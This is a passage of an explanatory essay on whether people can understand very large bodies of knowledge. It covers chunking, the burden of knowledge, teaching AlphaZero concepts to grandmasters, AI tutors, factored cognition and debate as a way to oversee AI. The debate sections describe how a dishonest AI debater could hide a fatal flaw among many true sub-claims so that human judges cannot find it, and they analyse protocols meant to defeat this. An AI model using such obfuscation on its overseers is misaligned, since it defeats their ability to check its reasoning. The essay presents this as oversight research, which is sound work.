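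| Skill | What the learner can do | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| A | Expand brackets such as (*p* + *q*)(*r* + *s*) | None |
| B | Read and write numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1 | None |
| C | Multiply two of these numbers | A and B |
| D | Work out the norm, *a*² + *b*² | B |
| E | Show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms | C and D |

Five skills have 32 possible combinations, but the prerequisites allow only nine: no skills, A, B, AB, BD, ABC, ABD, ABCD and ABCDE. Only five of the 120 possible orders for learning the skills work. A student who has just A and B is ready for C or D, and one who also has D is ready only for C. The teaching program ALEKS, which Falmagne helped to develop, uses such structures for whole school courses. It can find out which skills a student has with far fewer questions than there are skills, because a student who can do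 C almost certainly has A and B.

Knowledge spaces also allow more than one route to a skill. A student can find the largest value of *x*(10 − *x*) by completing the square or by calculus, so every knowledge state that includes this skill also includes at least one of those methods.

The most widely used version of the theory assumes that a learner can get from any state to any larger one by adding one skill at a time. This assumption about the subject being taught is very close to the claim that advanced knowledge can be taught piece by piece, and it would fail for skills that depend on one another. In Newton's mechanics, for instance, it is hard to explain force without mass or mass without force. Teachers get round this by giving a rough account of both and correcting it later, which works as long as the rough account is simple enough to learn by itself.

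### Parts that make sense only together

The Australian psychologist John Sweller uses the term "element interactivity" for the number of things a learner must consider at once. It is low for the symbols of the chemical elements, because a student can learn that Fe means iron without knowing any of the others. It is higher for balancing a chemical equation, because changing the amount of one substance affects the rest. A student cannot learn to do this by looking at each amount separately.

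Working memory limits how many interacting elements people can consider at once. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review put its capacity at about four items. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 people with experience in statistics to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. The participants did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. More patience would probably not have helped much, because the difficulty was holding all the relations in mind together.

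People get round the limit on short-term memory by chunking, or learning to treat a group of items as one. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games, each with about 25 pieces, for five seconds. On the first attempt, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With randomly placed pieces, the master did no better than the others. The master apparently remembered no more items than the beginner, but each item was a familiar group, such as a castled king with its pawns, rather than a single piece. Later experiments found a small advantage for masters on random boards, which sometimes contain a familiar group by chance.

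A mathematical definition, such as that of a norm, works as a chunk. But a student first has to form the chunk, and sometimes needs all of its parts at once to do so. Experiments that Edwina Pollock, Paul Chandler and Sweller published in 2002 suggest a solution. Some trainees learning to test electrical equipment first studied the steps without the reasons that connect them, and then studied the full explanation. Beginners taught this way understood the material better than beginners who got the full explanation both times. So part of a course may be worth learning even before it makes much sense to the student.

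Chunking can organize a very large number of facts so that a learner never has to think about more than a few things at once. If every new idea combines four earlier ones, twelve levels of ideas are enough to bring 4¹², or about 16.8 million, basic facts under a single idea. That is roughly one fact for each line of Alpöge's proof. But if no idea appears twice, the learner has to form about 5.6 million ideas, which takes 466 years at ten minutes each, 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master has about 50,000 chunks and needs around ten years to acquire them. Chunking therefore solves the problem of attention, but the total time stays within a human life only if the same ideas are useful in many places.

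### When the subject takes longer than a life

Scott Alexander's story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) is about a subject that people run out of time to learn. A king's messenger asks a guild of alchemists to interrupt their studies and save a dying prince. They refuse, and one of them explains why with an example from architecture.

Assume that a student needs one year to learn what took ten years to discover, that nobody can discover anything new before learning everything already known, and that people cannot divide the subject among themselves. Every architect works for 70 years. The first has nothing to learn and leaves 70 years of research. The second learns this in seven years, does 63 years of new research and leaves 133. If *K*ₙ is the amount of research that exists after *n* architects, then

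*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ + (70 − *K*ₙ/10).

The total approaches 700 years but never reaches it, because at 700 a student would need all 70 years to catch up. (The story's figure of 200 for the third architect should be 189.7, but the error does not affect the limit.) By the same arithmetic, the hundredth alchemist has less than a day left for research, so the guild cannot spare the prince any time.

The limit is the length of a career multiplied by how much faster people learn than they discover. Editors who rewrote the textbooks so that students learned 20 times as fast would raise the limit to 1,400 years. But editors can only rewrite what they have had time to understand, so the guild also needs people to teach the editors, and those teachers eventually run out of time too.

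The characters admit that architecture isn't really like this, because one person can work on walls and another on windows. Most other subjects can be divided too. But the story's assumptions fit a person who wants to understand a whole proof much better than they fit a community that wants to make progress, because the community can divide the proof among specialists, while the person still has to learn every part.

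### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, found signs of this problem in American patents. The evidence suggests that inventors who have more to learn study for longer, and that they also learn narrower fields and work with people who know other fields.

| What changed | How Jones measured it | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Age at first patent, for people aged 25 to 35 who first appear after 1985 | Up 0.66 years per decade |
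| Team size | Inventors named on each patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 |
| Specialisation | How rarely inventors working alone switch between 414 technical fields from one patent to the next | Up about 6 per cent per decade |

The ages are the weakest part of the data. The patent records do not include them, so Jones matched names and postcodes against a website of birth dates and found dates for about 56,000 inventors, who are not a random sample. The trend in team size is much more reliable because it appears in all 36 technical categories.

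Jones also estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where more knowledge lay behind an invention, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but people made their first inventions at almost the same age. An earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005), reports a typical age of 29 in 30 of the 36 categories. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required many more years of study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more knowledge to learn study a narrower part instead. If the average age at first invention kept rising by 0.66 years per decade, it would take more than five centuries to go from 30 to 65. The growth of knowledge therefore mostly narrows what each inventor knows, and delays first inventions only slightly.

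The pattern seems to hold for mathematicians too. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, by Brendel and Schweitzer, followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. Their age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors and the number of references in single-author papers. Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2008) finds that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors have fewer achievements at young ages than a century ago, with no compensating rise after middle age.

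But teams could also have grown because email made collaboration easier, equipment became more expensive, or people began to list helpers as authors. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used Soviet mathematics to separate these explanations. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the rest of the world, and their results became widely available within a few years around 1990. They had been far ahead in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and much less so in others. If new knowledge makes people collaborate, teams outside the Soviet Union should have grown most in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest.

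After the Soviet collapse, teams grew more in the subfields of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong. The average number of authors per paper in those subfields rose from 1.34 in the 20 years before the collapse to 1.78 in the 20 years after, compared with a rise from 1.26 to 1.55 in other subfields. After allowing for other differences, Agrawal and colleagues estimate the extra growth at about 8 per cent. Researchers in the Soviet-strong subfields also became more specialised and cited more Soviet work. The same thing happened in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs is an unlikely cause. This is good evidence that the burden of knowledge is real, but it is not the only reason for larger teams, since they also grew substantially in the other subfields.

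Some researchers think the burden is smaller than it looks. In UCLA Anderson Review, Esposito argues that ideas lose their value over time, so economists may overestimate how much a newcomer has to learn. Baten (2025) suggests that beginners may produce more disruptive work because they have not absorbed everything that came before. Both points are about discovery, where someone with a new approach can ignore an old theory. Understanding an existing proof still requires learning the theories it depends on.

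### Making old knowledge shorter

The amount a student has to learn can also fall. In the 2005 version of his model, Jones writes the depth of knowledge as *D* = *X*ᵟ, where *X* is the economy's productivity, and makes no assumption about the sign of *δ*. If *δ* is positive, each advance leaves the next generation with more to learn, but if it is negative, new ideas replace or simplify old ones so effectively that the next generation has less to learn.

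Some results in mathematics and physics have been reworked into forms that students can learn. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell stated his theory of electromagnetism in 20 equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside used vectors to rewrite them as the four that students now learn. The prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to *x*, was a research problem until Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved it in 1896. In 1997 Don Zagier published a complete four-page proof, based on a 1980 idea of D. J. Newman's, that an undergraduate can read after one course in complex analysis. Tao's canonicalization is this kind of work, and for the prime number theorem it took about a century.

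Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argue that researchers could do much more to explain their ideas. They compare a research field to a mountain that each generation makes higher. They regard much of the difficulty of the climb, which most people take pride in, as a debt left by earlier researchers who didn't explain their ideas well enough. A writer has to work out a good explanation only once, and it saves every reader effort. Olah's average blog post has more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours.

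Olah and Carter also warn that research debt takes a lot of work to repay. A good explanation often changes the idea it explains, through a new notation or a better definition, and this can take as much skill as the original discovery. Researchers get little credit for this work. Olah and Carter published the essay in *Distill*, a new journal meant to support such explanations. The journal went on hiatus in 2021, and its editors gave burnout as one of the reasons.

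Sweller's theory separates the load that comes from the material itself from the load that comes from its presentation, which helps to show how much of the debt people could remove. Better writing removes the load from presentation, but only a better idea, such as Heaviside's vectors or the colours on the chessboard, reduces the load from the material, and such an idea may not exist. Machine-written proofs add a new difficulty because nobody knows yet how much of each kind of load they contain. However, AI models could do a lot of the editing. The alchemists' editors were short of time because they had to learn the subject before they could rewrite it, and a model can read 17 million lines much faster than a person can.

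### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's knowledge comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues found many familiar human concepts inside its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

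They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

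at each step, where *z*⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ from a worse one. Many choices of *v* satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. Each such *v* is a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero was using when it made its plan.

Most candidate concepts were useless or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where a concept applied, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this taught the early version more than training on random positions did, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games could account for each remaining concept better than patterns in human games. This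 removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left, so fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates remained.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, and no two grandmasters got the same ones. They first solved four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a description of the concept, and finally solved new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

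| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, where Black could drive it away by pushing a pawn, and then to the same square. The apparently wasted move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

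The study had no control group of players who solved the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's continuations, or after studying unrelated ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely with such experienced players. As a control for the AI student, they also trained it on random positions. A similar comparison for people would have been easy to add if the grandmasters had had more time.

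The numbers are small as well. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3 when results vary this much between concepts. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but less clearly so.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the study does not show that people can learn everything AlphaZero knows. The first filter had already removed any concepts that an early version of AlphaZero could not learn from a few examples, and some of those may have been valuable. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could read familiar concepts from the early layers of another strong chess network with up to 85 per cent accuracy,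 but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The grandmasters also passed only part of the test for understanding. They applied something to new positions, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have gained mostly tacit knowledge.

### What trials of AI tutors can show

AI tutors can explain things in words and adapt to each student, which AlphaZero could not. Gregory Kestin and colleagues published one of the best randomised trials in 2025. In it, 194 students in a Harvard physics course had one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group exercises. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, and a random draw decided which topic they studied in which way. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, so the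 median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students also spent less time with the tutor, typically 49 minutes compared with an hour in class.

How much students learn with an AI tutor depends heavily on its design. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey, those who could use an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints written by teachers instead of answers did much better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

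Neither trial is strong evidence about research-level material. The Harvard students took their tests straight after an hour's lesson, while a new theory may take a year to learn. More importantly, their teachers already understood the subject completely. They knew which ideas had to come first and where students go wrong, and they had given the tutor a worked solution to every problem. No teacher could yet supply any of this for the hard estimate in the Riemann proof. An AI tutor would first have to work out the explanation and the order of the pieces itself, and its students could not easily tell whether it had got them right.

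## Whether reasoning can be split among people who each see a part

Many people who each handle a small piece of a problem might together reach the right answer, even if none of them ever learns the whole. This is a weaker goal than teaching each person the subject. In an approach called factored cognition, researchers split a large question into small ones and give each to someone who sees only that piece. An engineer who designs one module of a chip at least knows that it is for a chip, but a person working on part of a physics problem in this way might not know that the problem is about physics.

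The research non-profit Ought ran many of the experiments on this idea, which its *Factored Cognition* introduces with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and can pass parts of it to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on. With three levels of copies, about a million people would work on the question, for a total of about 126 working years. Alexander's alchemists ran out of time because each of them had to learn everything, but here nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

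In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version with no limit on the number of levels. It can work only if the questions get easier at lower levels, because if everybody passes on the question unchanged, nobody answers it. Christiano wanted to build AI systems from small pieces of reasoning that people could demonstrate and check, even when the whole was too long for anyone to follow.

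### A small tree of questions

One of Ought's practice questions was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog from Papua New Guinea. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) splits the question into the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells. With rough figures, the tree might continue like this:

- How many cells are in the frog? *Divide its volume by the volume of a cell: about 6 million.*
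  - What is the frog's volume? *Multiply its length, width and height: about 46 cubic millimetres.*
    - How long, wide and high is it? *About 7.7, 3 and 2 millimetres.*
  - What is the volume of one of its cells? *Treat the cell as a cube: 0.000008 cubic millimetres.*
    - How wide is the cell? *About 0.02 millimetres.*

Someone can look up the width of a cell without knowing why it's needed, but they might then choose a frog's egg, which is a single cell at least a millimetre wide. The final answer would be 46 cells or fewer, and somebody would probably notice the mistake. People would probably miss a width of 0.04 millimetres instead of 0.02, even though it would make the final answer eight times too small.

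### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, Ought tried a simpler arrangement in which people worked one after another. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles that required both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes and then left notes and code for the next, who had not seen the earlier work. Goldhaber and Evans expected a puzzle to take one person working alone 20 to 90 minutes. In 48 hours of play, the volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four.

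The longest chain had 41 players. An early player wrote a line of code that set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. One player recalled opening some puzzles to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

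The relay is weak evidence against factored cognition. Each puzzle got an average of 72 minutes, so some groups may have run out of time. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. The players could also see the original puzzle, whereas people deep in a tree of subquestions could not.

Ought's next trials split questions into actual trees of smaller questions. Ought (2018) reports seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people worked together, mostly on reading questions from an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The organisers still thought the group could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time.

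### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to judging them, which is often easier. A judge had to say what a critic thought of a music album, but could read only 650 characters, too few for the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge while the other was honest. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which another judge had to decide which expert's answer to believe. One tree of these games grew to 42 questions and was still unfinished after two months' work by 22 people. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

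A smaller experiment by Ought (2020) gave clearer results. For each of 49 film reviews, an expert made a claim that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported it with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against it. At least four judges then rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim passed only if every step did. The method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly under the most favourable way of combining the ratings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. It passed one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Another reasonable way of combining the ratings gave 59 per cent. The choice affected the result because judges who rated the same step often disagreed widely.

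Many of the mistakes involved evidence that no single piece contained. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear. In other cases, the sub-claims were all relevant, but the judges didn't notice that a necessary step in the argument was missing.

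Early tests with language models had a more basic problem, which was that the models often made mistakes. EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, arithmetic expressions with brackets inside brackets. At the first level of nesting, it got 66 per cent right when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. At the third level, these figures fell to 17 and 2 per cent. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If each step in a 100-step calculation independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole calculation has only a 37 per cent chance of being right.

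### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a way to avoid working through the whole tree. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One supports its answer with sub-claims, the other attacks one of them, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The two might narrow their dispute to which version of a library the program uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code. If every claim had 100 sub-claims, there would be a million claims three levels down, and the judge could settle the argument by checking one of them.

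There is some evidence that debate helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But debate depends on the honest side being able to find the faulty sub-claim.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that reasoning often can't be split among people who each see a part. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

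Prime numbers provide a simple example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly 99 of these assertions are true. The honest debater could not identify the false one without knowing roughly where the factor is.

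Spot checks are little help. If one step in 100 is wrong, checking five at random misses it 95 per cent of the time. If the debater divides each range into 100, and each of those into 100 again, there are a million assertions, and five random checks have a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the false one.

A debater can build such arguments for any false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is true, the false one is "if *A*, then *F*", since *F* is false. If *A* is false, the false one is "*A*", since logicians count "if *A*, then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. Someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which assertion to attack. The debater can then defend both assertions in the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds there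 are 128 assertions, only one of which is false.

In the RSA example, the judge might notice that the honest argument is short and the dishonest one is not. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because honest ones could also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano's explanation is that an expert may see the answer quickly by using concepts that took years to learn, but needs a much longer argument to justify it to a layperson without them. Those concepts may not help to find a flaw in the longer argument. However, Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

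Obfuscation is a danger when the steps of an argument require human judgement and there are too many for people to check, as in a long written account of a machine's proof. A formal proof avoids this danger because a program checks every step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is. The debate has five steps:

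1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability of yes. Alice is more likely to earn a small reward the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are, separately and in combination. If these estimates imply a different probability for the claim above, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
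4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with higher stakes each time.
5. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last estimate was from this verdict, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the RSA example, he could say that exactly one of the 100 assertions is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates would then be 99 per cent for each assertion and zero for the conclusion, which are consistent with each other. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's estimate is probably wrong by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

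The main theorem is that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can secure a certain minimum reward, and that Bob can keep her average reward below it if she often gives wrong answers. Bob does this by using a limited amount of computing beyond Alice's to find estimates that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. But the limit on this extra computing grows very fast with the number of sub-claims at each step, *q*, because it contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to split 100 ranges over several steps.

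The new rules make some true arguments fail. If an honest Alice gives a valid proof with many steps, Bob can lower his estimate for each step a little and make the conclusion look very unlikely. Alice's argument therefore has to be stable. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors combine in the worst way.

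For example, suppose that 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. At least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. For a proof with 100 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1 per cent risk of being wrong, and exactly one step is always wrong, the conclusion is certain to fail. The method therefore suits medicine much better than mathematics, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument.

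Dishonest arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, so the stability requirement reduces usefulness but not safety. A step can easily go wrong, as one did in the paper itself. Its first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem faulty. Three of the six authors later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler method for the same kind of argument. Alice states which sub-claims are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that he can calculate. If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single bad study would overturn her conclusion, so Bob objects. If she says 66 and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those studies don't support it, and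 Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one. In an argument with three levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 64. Two hundred such debates would catch her about 96 per cent of the time. A full search would cover 970,299 claims.

The older guarantee held only on average over many questions, but this one holds for each question. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only to get verdicts. Both methods assume that people give the right verdict on the simplest claims, but Ought's judges often disagreed about steps only a few lines long. If people share a bias about such claims, repeating the debate will not remove it.

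### Whether the tree understands

If a tree of people reliably answers hard questions, does it understand the answers? In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows the rules and replies to written questions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

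According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

That answer is less convincing against a tree of people, because they know what their own questions mean. Someone who learned everything the people in the frog tree know, including how the answers fit together, would understand the estimate. With a million people, no one person would have the time or memory to learn it all, but that doesn't show that the tree lacks understanding.

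The ability test is more useful here, and passing it takes more than a correct answer. The people in the tree would together have to explain why dividing the two volumes in the frog estimate gives the number of cells. They should be able to adapt the estimate to a salamander of the same size, whose cells may be much larger, by changing only the branch about cells. If somebody reported that the answer was eight times too small, they would have to trace the error to the width of the cell and correct it.

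Finding and fixing mistakes is the hardest part of reasoning in a large tree. The ship's navigators were good at it because their knowledge overlapped, but factored cognition deliberately gives each person as little context as possible. The 41 programmers could not find one bad line of code. With an obfuscated argument, everyone may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Prover-estimator debate makes such an argument lose even if no one locates the flaw, so it can protect people from a false conclusion without helping them understand, individually or together, what went wrong.

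Avigad allows communities to have the abilities that make up understanding, so on his account a tree that passed all three parts of the test would understand the answer. Kvanvig would deny this unless the tree had a mind that grasped how the pieces fit together. On either account, the person who asked the question might still know only the answer. To understand it, they would have to question the tree until they could explain, adapt and repair the reasoning themselves. For 126 working years of reasoning, that could take longer than a lifetime.

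## Whether anything is beyond human understanding in principle

A person with several lifetimes to spare might be able to work through such a tree until nothing in it was unclear. The physicist David Deutsch thinks the worst obstacle people ever face is a shortage of time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The opposing view is that the human mind, like any other organ, has a particular design that permanently prevents it from understanding some explanations.

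### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Passages from the book in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, and two later interviews give the argument roughly as follows:

1. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
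2. A human brain is a universal computer, and so is a person with a pencil and enough paper.
3. Whatever happens in a cleverer being's mind is a physical process, which a universal computer can reproduce.
4. The cleverer being can therefore differ from people only in its speed, its memory and the programs it runs.
5. People can add speed and memory by using tools, and can acquire new programs by learning.
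6. So people can understand any explanation that the cleverer being can.

The premises about computation go back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that one simple machine can imitate every other machine of its kind. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), Deutsch says that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have faster computers with more memory, but those computers couldn't compute anything ours can't. He regards this as a claim about physics, so a new physical theory could overturn it.

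Someone who agrees with Rees might answer that the visitors' brains have special equipment, which humans lack, for grasping certain concepts. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that this equipment could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that calculated the same signals could do the same job for anyone. He argues in the book that if no tool or device could help, the claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

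### Carrying out steps without understanding them

The argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding what it does. Nanda and colleagues found that a small neural network used angles and trigonometry to calculate remainders. Somebody could work through that network with a pencil, get the right remainder after hundreds of thousands of multiplications, and might never notice the angles. Searle's Chinese room is a similar case, in which he imagined giving the right replies in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

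A commenter in the online discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extraordinarily fast. The value *A*(5, 5) is 3 less than a tower of twos whose height is itself too large to write out. A person with endless paper and time could work out every digit and learn very little from it. The commenter adds that people can also understand things without computing them. For example, it can be shown that *A*(5, 5) ends in 3, because every tower of three or more twos ends in 6 (16, 65,536 and so on). This is because a power of 2 ends in 6 whenever its exponent is a multiple of 4.

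Deutsch does not say that following steps is enough. He further conjectures that people are universal explainers, meaning that a mind able to create explanations in general can create any explanation. He concedes in the book that there could be levels in between, but he knows of no good argument for them and tentatively assumes there are none.

This conjecture is attractive because a computer needs only a few simple abilities to be universal. But a person has to build each new explanation from what they already understand and can't wipe their brain and start again, whereas a programmer can load any program into a computer. The premise that people can acquire new programs by learning therefore assumes much of what Deutsch wants to prove. Adding a new part to the brain would avoid this difficulty, but it would show only that people could be changed into beings who understand.

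### Minds as organs

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of that theory. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn can therefore answer Deutsch's charge about the supernatural, because electrons are natural even though monkeys can't understand them. The world may have an explanation that only some kinds of mind can reach.

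McGinn's own candidate for a closed subject is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but thinks people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and examining the brain shows them only cells and signals.

The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but nobody will ever train one to turn right at every prime number.

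Biology makes it likely that human minds have limits, but it doesn't show that any true explanation lies beyond them. A universal computer also has a fixed design, yet it can perform any computation that any other computer can. Human minds might likewise be able to understand any explanation that any other mind can. Chomsky replies to Deutsch that an endless supply of new explanations need not include all of them, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek. This is a good answer to arguments that rest on endless progress alone, but the example also supports Deutsch's view, because English speakers can learn Greek.

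Language and writing weaken the comparison with rats. A person can learn from a teacher what a prime number is, and can keep a long proof on paper while thinking about one line of it, whereas a rat would have to discover primes by itself and without paper to try out divisors. Chomsky himself notes that people can use instruments to match some of the navigational abilities of ants and bees.

Still, a definition helps only a reader who can grasp its terms, so there could be concepts that no amount of writing would convey. People have eventually grasped many difficult ideas, but this is weak evidence that no such concepts exist, because any list of difficult ideas would leave out those that nobody could form.

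### Whether a limit would be visible from inside

McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could not explain why ice melts. But it might notice that melting needs an explanation and never find one. People could likewise be aware of a limit to their understanding without being able to overcome it.

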